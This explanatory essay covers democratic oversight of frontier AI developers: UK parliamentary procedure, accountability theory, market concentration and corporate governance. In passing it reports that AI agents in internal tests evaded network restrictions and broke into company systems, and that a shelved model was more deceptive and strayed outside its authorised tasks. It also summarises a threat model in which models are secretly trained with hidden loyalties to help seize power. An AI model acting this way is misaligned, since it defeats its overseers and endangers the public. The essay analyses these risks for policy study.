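# Democratic oversight of advanced AI developers

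## What democratic oversight means and how the UK Parliament works

Democratic oversight of advanced AI means that voters, through the people they elect and the public bodies those people set up, control the companies that build the most capable AI models. The central question is who may decide whether a company builds such a model or releases it to the public. In the United Kingdom in early December 2026, companies made that decision themselves. Data protection, equality and other general laws covered much of what companies did with AI, but no Act of Parliament required a company to get permission before training or releasing a general-purpose model, or to let the state test it first.

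Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A company that trains a model is its developer, while a bank, hospital or software firm that uses the model in a product or service is a deployer. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that firms headquartered in those two countries develop the majority of the most advanced models, and that this puts them outside the UK's jurisdiction.

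Developers decide how large a model to train, on what data, and with what abilities in view. They decide how their own staff may use it, for instance to write code or run research, before anyone outside the company has seen it. They decide when to release it, to whom, and in what form. A company can later withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers, but not an open-weight model, whose trained parameters it has published, because anyone may already have a copy. Developers also set their own safety thresholds, the test results at which they would add safeguards or hold a model back. The Committee found gaps in the UK's arrangements at each of these points.

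### Accountability and its parts

Politicians use "accountability" loosely to mean openness, responsiveness or good conduct in general. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A researcher can check a real arrangement against this definition. Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, was writing about officials and institutions of the European Union, but the definition fits a company equally well.

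Suppose a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers. The developer is the actor and a regulator is the forum. The developer must hand over its safety tests and justify its decision to release the model. The regulator's staff question the engineers and conclude that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, so they fine the company or order it to withdraw the model. Accountability requires both that the company has to answer and that the regulator can act on its findings.

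Bovens wrote "consequences" where others had written "sanctions", and the broader word matters for AI. Ombudsmen often have no power to punish, yet they get people redress. A minister may have to resign even though no written rule requires it. Having to answer in front of television cameras can count as a consequence, and so can a veto, where the forum blocks the actor's decision. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequence itself. For example, auditors expose waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. The consequence only has to be possible. This definition is perhaps too generous for very rich companies. If bad press counts as a consequence, many weak arrangements pass, and one still has to ask how the penalty compares with what the company stands to gain by going ahead.

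Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applied the same idea to AI and illustrated it with Magna Carta. Clause 61 of the 1215 charter made twenty-five barons the forum. Any four could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and if he gave none, the barons could use force. Kun often describes the AI itself as the party that must answer, although a model cannot pay a fine or lose its job. In the working version of the scheme, the forum questions "a responsible party", which for a frontier model means the developer.

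Kun sees two obstacles. The first is that powerful actors can refuse scrutiny. Makers of network equipment submit to testing because customers will not buy a device that fails to connect with others, and car owners submit to inspections because the law requires them. Kun thinks neither commercial nor legal pressure is yet strong enough to work reliably on AI. The second obstacle is that the forum depends on the actor for most of what it learns, and even specialists cannot fully explain how a model reaches its outputs.

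Another difficulty is that accountability in Bovens's sense applies to what an actor has already done. It influences future conduct mainly because actors foresee the judgement and adjust. This works tolerably when a company can repair a mistake, but badly for an open-weight release, which nobody can undo. That is why so much of the argument about AI concerns powers that apply before release.

Oversight is democratic when the line of accountability ends with the voters: the developer answers to a regulator or minister, the minister answers to Parliament, and MPs answer to their constituents at an election. Bovens's conditions alone don't make accountability democratic, because a chief executive who answers to shareholders and can be dismissed by them meets every condition.

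### Four kinds of oversight

Debates about AI often run together four activities that different people carry out with different powers.

| Kind of oversight | Who carries it out | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A public agency with legal powers | In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about a month |
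| Legislative scrutiny | Members of a parliament | A committee of MPs questions witnesses about AI safety and publishes a report |
| Public participation | Citizens themselves | A citizens' assembly, whose members a lottery selects, hears evidence and recommends which risks from AI are acceptable |
| Corporate governance | A company's directors and staff | A developer's board decides whether a new model is safe enough under the company's own policy |

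People most readily mistake participation for accountability. Bovens criticised the European Commission for blurring the two when it proposed to become more accountable by consulting more widely. Consultation lets people give their views before a decision is made. This may improve the decision and make it more legitimate, but it does not let them demand a justification afterwards or impose consequences for a bad one. Transparency is not enough for accountability either. A developer that publishes its test results gives a forum information, but somebody still has to read the results, ask questions and be able to act.

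Corporate governance can be strict and move faster than a public body. Its weakness as oversight is that the company writes the rules, applies them and may change them.

### How a bill becomes law

Only Parliament can give a UK regulator new legal powers over developers, so its procedures largely determine what oversight is possible. Parliament has two Houses. Voters elect the 650 members of the House of Commons (MPs), but not the members of the House of Lords (peers). The party with a majority in the Commons normally forms the government, which controls most of the Commons timetable.

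A bill is a draft law. At first reading, the House hears its title. At second reading, members debate its principle and can vote the bill down. In committee, they go through it line by line. At report stage, the House considers further amendments, and third reading is the last debate on the whole text. The other House then repeats these stages. If it changes anything, the bill goes back and forth until both Houses agree on the same text. The King then gives Royal Assent, and the bill becomes an Act.

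Ministers introduce government bills, which can take more than a year to pass even with the government's support. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services and their suppliers, had its first reading in the Commons on 12 November 2025, its second reading on 6 January 2026 and its committee stage in February, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that MPs were considering the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026 and that the Lords were due to take the bill up again on 7 December.

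The bill also had to survive the end of a session. A session usually lasts about a year and runs from one State Opening, when the King reads out the government's programme, to the next. When it ends, every unfinished bill falls and has to start again from the beginning, unless the Commons has agreed to carry it over. Only a minister can propose carrying over an ordinary public bill, meaning one that changes the general law, and the bill still falls if a general election comes first. MPs agreed to carry over the cyber bill on the day of its second reading. The new session opened on 13 May 2026, and the next day the government reintroduced the bill at report stage, where it had left off.

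### Bills from outside the government

An MP or peer who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill. Few become law, mostly because they run out of time. In the Commons, a ballot at the start of each session selects twenty MPs, whose bills get priority on thirteen Fridays. Debate on those Fridays stops at 2.30 pm, so an opponent who is still speaking then can block a bill without a vote, unless its supporters force one, which requires the support of at least a hundred MPs.

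The Ten Minute Rule lets other MPs speak for up to ten minutes in favour of a new bill. One opponent may reply for up to ten minutes, and the House then decides whether to let the MP introduce the bill. The slot is in prime time, so MPs use it to publicise a cause, and the resulting bills rarely get any further. A typical entry in UK Parliament's *Order Paper for Monday 26 October 2026* (2026) allots twenty minutes to James Naish's motion on building developers' contributions to infrastructure, before an afternoon on a government bill.

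The Lords hold their own ballot at the start of a session to set the order in which peers introduce their bills. A high place means an early second reading. The Lords have no 2.30 cut-off, so a private member's bill can pass there comfortably and then be given no time in the Commons. Lord Holmes of Richmond's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill began in the Lords in November 2023 and fell when the session ended in May 2024.

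### Rules that ministers make

Much of UK law is delegated legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act, usually in documents called statutory instruments. Under the negative procedure, an instrument becomes or stays law unless either House votes against it, normally within forty days. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses have to vote in favour. Under either procedure, members can almost never amend the text, and they nearly always accept it. The Commons last rejected an instrument in 1979. Even approval can be a formality on the floor of the House. The agenda for 26 October 2026 marks the motions to approve statutory instruments "No debate", because a small committee of MPs generally holds any debate beforehand.

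AI changes faster than Parliament can pass Acts. One answer is a framework bill, which sets up bodies and principles and leaves most of the detailed rules to later regulations. Ministers can then update the rules in months, but Parliament gives up the chance to amend them.

The cyber bill shows the trade-off on a small scale. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper, in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, reported that its purpose was to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause far more widely, as broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require tests of their models. Smith also objected that the amendment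 arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving one real chance to examine it. This slightly overstates the problem, because MPs must still consider anything the Lords add to a Commons bill. But by then the line-by-line committee work is over, and a clause that leaves its detail to regulations gives members less to examine.

### Select committees

Besides considering bills, Parliament examines government and industry through select committees, which are cross-party groups of MPs, peers or both. They choose subjects, take evidence and publish reports. The Joint Committee on Human Rights states in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that its powers include requiring documents and written evidence and examining witnesses. It held ten oral evidence sessions for its AI inquiry, and the witnesses included technology firms, regulators and the Minister for AI.

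In Bovens's terms, a select committee is a forum that can question and judge, but it depends on others to impose most consequences because it cannot fine a developer, halt a model or change the law. It can embarrass a witness in public and make recommendations to the government, which by convention replies within about two months and can reject them.

### The AI Security Institute and the state of the law

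The public body closest to frontier models is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a research organisation inside government that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament as Minister for AI, Narayan (2026) said AISI had more than 100 technical staff and argued that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks.

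AISI is not a regulator, and it sees models before release because developers agree to show them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that this cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Bovens allows for duties that an actor takes on voluntarily, so a developer's promise to submit to testing is a form of accountability, but a weak one because the company can end it whenever it likes.

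Successive governments have preferred to regulate AI at the point of use. Existing regulators for fields such as finance, medicine and data protection deal with how AI is used in those fields, and no general rules govern its development. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that this left the law patchy, with no single body to coordinate it, and in September 2026 it called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety and governance of frontier AI.

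That was still the position in early December. The cyber bill had not become law, and in any case it concerns network security. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law on frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he feared Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law, and that he opposed making independent pre-release tests a legal duty. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, maintained that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

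## How much influence a few developers hold

The Business Secretary's fear of losing access to the most advanced models suggests that Britain already depends on a few foreign companies. Their influence builds in stages. A developer needs computing power, the money to pay for it, and staff who know how to train a large model. A good model attracts users, whose payments help raise money for more computing power. Once businesses and public bodies have built their work around the product, a government that wants to restrain the developer also has to consider how it would manage without the service.

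### From computing power to dependence

Researchers measure computing power, or compute, by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. Epoch AI also calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024.

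OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million, and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. OpenAI's total had grown about seventeenfold in two years.

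Keeping up at that rate is expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute. That is about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's pace, so Anthropic can meet its commitments only if it keeps growing or raising money. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

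Skilled staff are scarce as well. When Meta set out to catch up in late 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages and hand-delivered soup to some of them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The same people move between rival developers and take their knowledge with them.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and large firms have also adopted AI products quickly. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at large companies and found that 44% of the companies were using Anthropic's models in their actual operations. The Decoder reported that the figure for OpenAI in the same survey was 78%. In a larger survey from March 2026, summarised by SaaStr, the figures were 56% for OpenAI, 48% for Anthropic's Claude and 40% for Google's Gemini. These figures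 add up to more than 100% because many firms use several suppliers. Such firms can switch more easily than those that have built everything on a single model, so wide use doesn't prove deep dependence.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities commonly measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To calculate it, one squares each firm's percentage share and adds up the results:

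HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four firms have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The squares of these shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 3,000. The index would be 10,000 if one firm had the whole market, and 100 if a hundred firms had 1% each. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest firm here has 40% of the market but accounts for more than half the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same result, which here is about 3.3.

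Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market that scores above 1,800 on the index is highly concentrated. This is not illegal in itself, but the US authorities presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it raises the score by more than 100 points. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, their combined share of 30% would contribute 900 points instead of 500. The index would rise by 400, and the firms would have to rebut the presumption.

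Researchers have to estimate market shares for AI, and the result depends heavily on what they count. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that a dozen providers shared the use of frontier models, which gave an index of about 1,150. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculated an index of 2,086 for early 2026, down from 4,558 three years earlier, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. Du described the market as moderately concentrated, but used a threshold of 2,500 that the US authorities dropped in 2023, and the market is highly concentrated by the current threshold.

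Estimates of business use differ even more. Aigazine reported 2025 estimates from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that gave Anthropic a 40% share, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%, for an index of about 2,830. The a16z survey gave OpenAI about 56% of spending on models, which alone adds more than 3,100 points to the index. Each firm has invested in the company its survey ranked first. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, as AI CERTS's *Evolving LLM Market* points out, and a16z has invested in OpenAI.

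| What is counted | Date | HHI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | August 2026 | about 1,150 | Akimitsu |
| Market for language models | Early 2026 | 2,086 | Du |
| Business use of models | 2025 | about 2,830 | Calculated from shares in Aigazine |
| Compute used by five developers | December 2025 | about 2,220 | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| Cloud services | August 2026 | 1,410 | Akimitsu |
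| High-bandwidth memory chips | August 2026 | 4,174 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced chip packaging | August 2026 | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | August 2026 | 10,000 | Akimitsu |

The compute figure of 2,220 mostly reflects the decision to count only five firms, because any five firms score at least 2,000, even if they are all the same size. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. Measured against that total, the same five developers contribute only about 325 points.

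Akimitsu concluded that the debate about competition focuses on the wrong layer of the industry, because chipmaking is far more concentrated than model development. That is a fair point about supply, since a single company makes the machines that print leading-edge chips. But it matters less for democratic oversight, because that company does not decide which safety tests a model has to pass.

A national average can also hide concentration in particular uses. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) examined a year of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. A few commercial providers dominated translation, programming, and legal and health work. A government that wants to build its own model would struggle to displace them in those areas.

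The index also treats competitors as independent, and AI companies often are not. Google competes with Anthropic, has invested in it and rents it chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, now part of SpaceX, up to $15 billion a year to rent one entire data centre and part of another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced such ties between companies and found the supply chain around models fairly concentrated. It counted relationships without regard to their size, and weighting them by revenue would probably have produced a higher concentration score. A cloud company that can cut off a developer's access to chips also has power over that developer that market shares don't measure.

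A low market concentration index would not mean that AI developers are accountable to the public. Five equal competitors could offer customers a real choice without any of them being subject to public oversight.

### Campaign money and access to ministers

Economic power can turn into political power. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued that a dominant firm has the means and motive to seek political influence, which it can then use to protect its position. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on US federal lobbying in 2025, according to their disclosures. Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with a candidate.

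Two political spending networks were prominent. Executives and investors connected with OpenAI provided much of the money for Leading the Future, while Public First, which favours more regulation, received $20 million from Anthropic. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the super PACs backed by OpenAI and a16z aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarised Sledge's analysis of official records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million was spent supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote an AI regulation bill in New York and lost his race.

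Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed also lost in November, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). So the money did not reliably buy seats. Its effect on the politicians who won is harder to see, because election results don't show whether a legislator dropped a bill for fear of a $10 million campaign. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue, which is unlikely to have been his opponents' aim.

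British law limits what parties and candidates can spend, so access to government matters more than campaign money. The public can see only part of that access. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a brief description of the subject, but the statutory register of lobbyists covers consultants and not a company's own staff. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, had discussed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a plan to give everyone in Britain a paid version of ChatGPT. The plan could have cost £2 billion, and Kyle reportedly never took it seriously.

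The government also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, covering the use of their models in public services and cooperation with AISI. The memoranda are not legally binding, but they mean that the government is seeking investment and technical help from companies it may later have to regulate.

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing", according to SCL's summary of its report. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, because officials may rely on the firms for expertise and absorb their view of the problem. The Committee also warned that a small number of firms might quickly take control of a critical market. It thought fears of human extinction from AI were exaggerated,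 but still wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

### Who controls the companies

Founders control some developers. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company, so other shareholders cannot outvote them.

Anthropic has tried to limit the power of its investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, identifies it as a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic also set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. When it announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would eventually choose a majority of the board, but that a large enough majority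 of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of OpenAI's business and can dismiss its members. After a restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation held about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, obtained safety commitments before allowing the restructuring.

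A board's formal power may have little effect when staff and investors oppose it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

Outsiders can enforce little of this. Delaware law lets shareholders with a minimum stake sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance its aims, but a member of the public whom the company harms cannot. Investors can sue if a company misleads them when selling shares, though that law is meant to protect their money. The two attorneys general can act against OpenAI's charity, and they answer to American voters. None of these routes is open to a British citizen or to Parliament.

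Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that at most developers, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They propose that each company name the person who can halt training or release, and show that this person has used or tested that power.

### What companies decided alone in autumn 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the leading developers said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Earlier in the year, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests had got around network restrictions and broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand its significance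 until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, having set the standard, run the tests and judged the results itself.

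Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a model and depends on its assumptions, but it is consistent with the basic difficulty that one company's pause does not slow its competitors. Anthropic can also reverse the decision, and in February it had dropped an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally.

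On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, The Next Web reported. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable, but offered to work with OpenAI on it.

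An agreement of this kind could achieve more than a pause by a single company, because each company could slow down without falling behind the others that signed. But the companies would still choose the limit and judge whether they had kept to it. Competition law might also be an obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The companies' existing commitments also discourage slowing down. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have bet on speed, and a developer that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for chips will find it expensive to leave them idle.

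These decisions may well have made people safer. But in each case the company chose when to stop and will choose when to start again, and no public body could have ordered or extended the delay.

### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) considered a much more extreme outcome in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Their argument starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, so a coup can fail because enough of them refuse. The argument concerns future AI that equals or surpasses the best human experts at planning, weapons design, persuasion and cyber attack. It runs roughly as follows:

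1. Governments, armies and companies replace much of their staff with AI, because it is cheaper and better. A leader then no longer needs the consent of the people who used to do the work.
2. The leader has the AI built to obey him or her personally. Unlike a human workforce, it would contain nobody who might refuse an illegal order or warn the press.
3. Alternatively, someone at a developer secretly trains a model to serve one person while it behaves normally in tests. If that model helps to build its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on, even to systems that an army later buys.
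4. A few people may also gain sole access to the best models. If AI speeds up AI research, a developer could pull ahead of its rivals and keep its strongest model for internal use, where a handful of executives could direct the equivalent of a huge expert workforce.
5. The group uses these advantages to take over by force, or a head of government uses them to remove courts, elections and other checks one at a time.

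Someone plotting to seize power would not need all of these advantages. A president who already commands the army might need only obedient AI soldiers, while a company's chief executive would probably need either a large technical lead or AI systems with secret loyalties.

Some of the conditions for exclusive access are in place. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that developers increasingly use highly capable models for their own research with limited outside oversight. They cite a statement by Anthropic that its Mythos Preview model had made staff about four times as productive on average. The argument that exclusive access could enable a coup depends on much more capable AI, able to replace most of an army or a civil service, and nobody has shown a system that can do that.

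Competition between developers is the main evidence against a lasting monopoly on the best AI. OpenAI's share of the market nearly halved in three years. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% in eighteen months, according to Du's figures. In early 2025, DeepSeek sold a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, for $0.55 per million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), while OpenAI's rival model cost $15. DeepSeek also publishes its models' parameters, so its customers can keep running them whatever the company or its government later decides.

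Prices for models of comparable ability have fallen steeply too. Du found that the price of the cheapest group of models halved about every 1.1 years. If many organisations can afford similar systems, a would-be dictator has less of an advantage, and defenders can use AI to look for hidden loyalties or stop an attack. The five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, so other organisations have chips to run rival models.

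This evidence has limits. Prices at the top of the market have not fallen steadily, and the strongest model may not be for sale. Compute could also become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because that growth would need vast new investment in chip production. Open-weight models also spread dangerous abilities as well as useful ones.

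Competition between companies gives the least protection against a government. A head of state who controls the army's AI is not constrained by market competition, and having ten competing suppliers would not help if all their systems obeyed that person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar included political leaders among the possible plotters for this reason. Moving control of the models from chief executives to ministers would not remove that danger unless courts, legislators and independent officials could check the ministers.

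## Arguments for and against democratic control

Even if a few companies hold great influence over AI, that alone does not mean the public should control them. Surgeons make decisions on which other people's lives depend, but few people think patients should vote on how to operate. Supporters of democratic control have to show why decisions about frontier AI are different, while opponents have to show why companies should keep making them.

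A hypothetical case helps to test both sides. A company finds that a model it has trained can discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. General release would give the model to defenders and criminals alike. Limited release to chosen users, such as the firms that maintain the software, would let them fix the flaws first. If the company released the model to nobody, the flaws would remain until someone else found them.

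### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things people mean by the phrase. Technology executives often promise to democratise AI, and in their sense general release might seem the democratic choice.

| What people want to spread | Means and examples | In the cyber case |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Cheap access and simple interfaces, such as Microsoft's plan to put AI into every application | General release |
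| Development of AI | Shared models and computing power, as when over 1,000 volunteers built BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages | Publication of the model's parameters |
| Profits from AI | Taxes, or a "windfall clause" by which a firm promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profits | A share of the revenue for the public, whoever gets access |
| Governance of AI | Laws, public hearings and citizens' assemblies | A public decision on whether to release the model, and to whom |

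These aims can conflict. If the public wants to restrict the cyber model, giving the public more control over the decision means limiting use. Seger and colleagues argue that governance should take precedence, because wider use or development is desirable only if the people it affects would accept it. People can also benefit from a tool without having access to it. For example, a few researchers could use an AI system under strict controls to discover drugs, and everyone could have the medicines.

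Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended publishing its models by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But a company that publishes a model is also unelected, and it makes a decision for everyone that nobody can reverse. According to an essay in New Global Politics, the value of democracy lies in a fair and equal procedure for deciding matters of public concern. Access to a model does not by itself provide that procedure, and neither does a fair distribution of profits, since an unelected ruler could also share out money fairly.

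### People at risk should have a say

The most direct argument for democratic governance concerns risk:

1. Releasing the cyber model would expose millions of people to a serious risk.
2. Most of them did not choose the risk and could not avoid it by refusing to use the product.
3. People should have a say in whether others expose them to a serious risk that they cannot avoid.
4. So the public should have a say in whether the company releases the model.

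Seger and colleagues defend democratic governance on similar grounds, as a way to make decisions reflect the wishes of the people they affect. An international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, offers some support for this view. As Singhal (2026) points out in *The Conscience Fallacy*, it defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society. But AI developers choose the thresholds in their own safety frameworks, so a company can show that a model has passed its tests without showing that the people at risk would accept those thresholds.

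Robert Nozick gave a reason to doubt the third premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her choice will greatly affect all four, but that doesn't entitle them to vote on whom she marries. Being affected by a decision is therefore not enough to give someone a say in it. The hospital patient's case is different because the patient has a right that nobody break into the hospital's computers, whereas no suitor has a right to marry the woman. The argument withstands this objection if it covers only harms from which people have a right to protection. This narrower version applies to the cyber model but not to most of what an AI company decides, such as its prices or the tone of its chatbot.

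The argument that people should have a say in the risks others impose on them supports a fair procedure for setting rules about dangerous models, but not a veto for each person. Every driver puts others at risk without asking them, and if each pedestrian could refuse, nobody could drive, so voters accept common traffic rules instead. The argument doesn't settle who should take part in the procedure, because a model that an American company releases can endanger a British patient as easily as a Californian one, and no parliament represents them both.

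### Those who hold power owe a justification

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, starts with power instead of risk. He explains that one party has power over another if it can make the other's life go better or worse, change the other's options, or shape what the other believes and wants. How much this power matters depends on the size of the effects, how much of a person's life they reach, and how many people are subject to them. For example, a company that could shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent in an evenly divided country would have little power over any one voter but might decide the election.

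Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, builds an argument about justification on this idea:

1. Some people use computer systems to govern others, meaning that they set and enforce the rules under which others live.
2. Governing is legitimate only if those who do it have the proper authority and follow proper procedures, however good the results.
3. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether these conditions hold.
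4. They can tell only if the people in power explain their decisions.
5. So people who govern through AI owe an explanation to the whole community.

For Lazar, telling a person why a system refused her a loan is not enough. As *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises his view, the public must also be able to judge whether the training data were suitable evidence, whether the process was robust, and whether the system made the right decisions for the right reasons.

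A developer could answer that it sells a product and does not govern anyone, since its customers agreed to the terms and can leave. Lazar (2024), in lectures on the Algorithmic City, replies that AI systems remove options in a way that ordinary laws do not. A person can disobey a law and risk the penalty, but when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, users cannot choose to break the rule, at least through that model. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, also argues that such design choices are governance and must meet the standards of just government.

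This reply is fairly convincing for a limited release of the cyber model, because the company would choose which banks and hospitals could repair their systems first, and those left out could not appeal. It is less convincing for a model that the company keeps to itself, because the company is not yet using it to govern anyone, although someone might steal it.

A full explanation could also help attackers, though the company could publish its reasons and procedures while withholding the flaws. Even then, the public might know exactly why the company was releasing the model and still be unable to stop the release. Lazar's argument thus supports a duty to disclose more directly than it supports a public veto. But his condition of proper authority also raises the question of who gave the company the right to decide.

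### Freedom from unchecked power

On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, a developer's power is a problem even if the company behaves well and keeps its model from criminals. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) and earlier work, Pettit argued that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in her life, even if that power goes unused. A kind master may never interfere with an enslaved person, but that person still depends on the master's goodwill. If Pettit is right, and a developer can expose people to grave danger whenever it likes, then its restraint does not make them free. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 is an example of such restraint, since the company could end it at will. On Pettit's view, people need a check that the company cannot remove and that they share control over.

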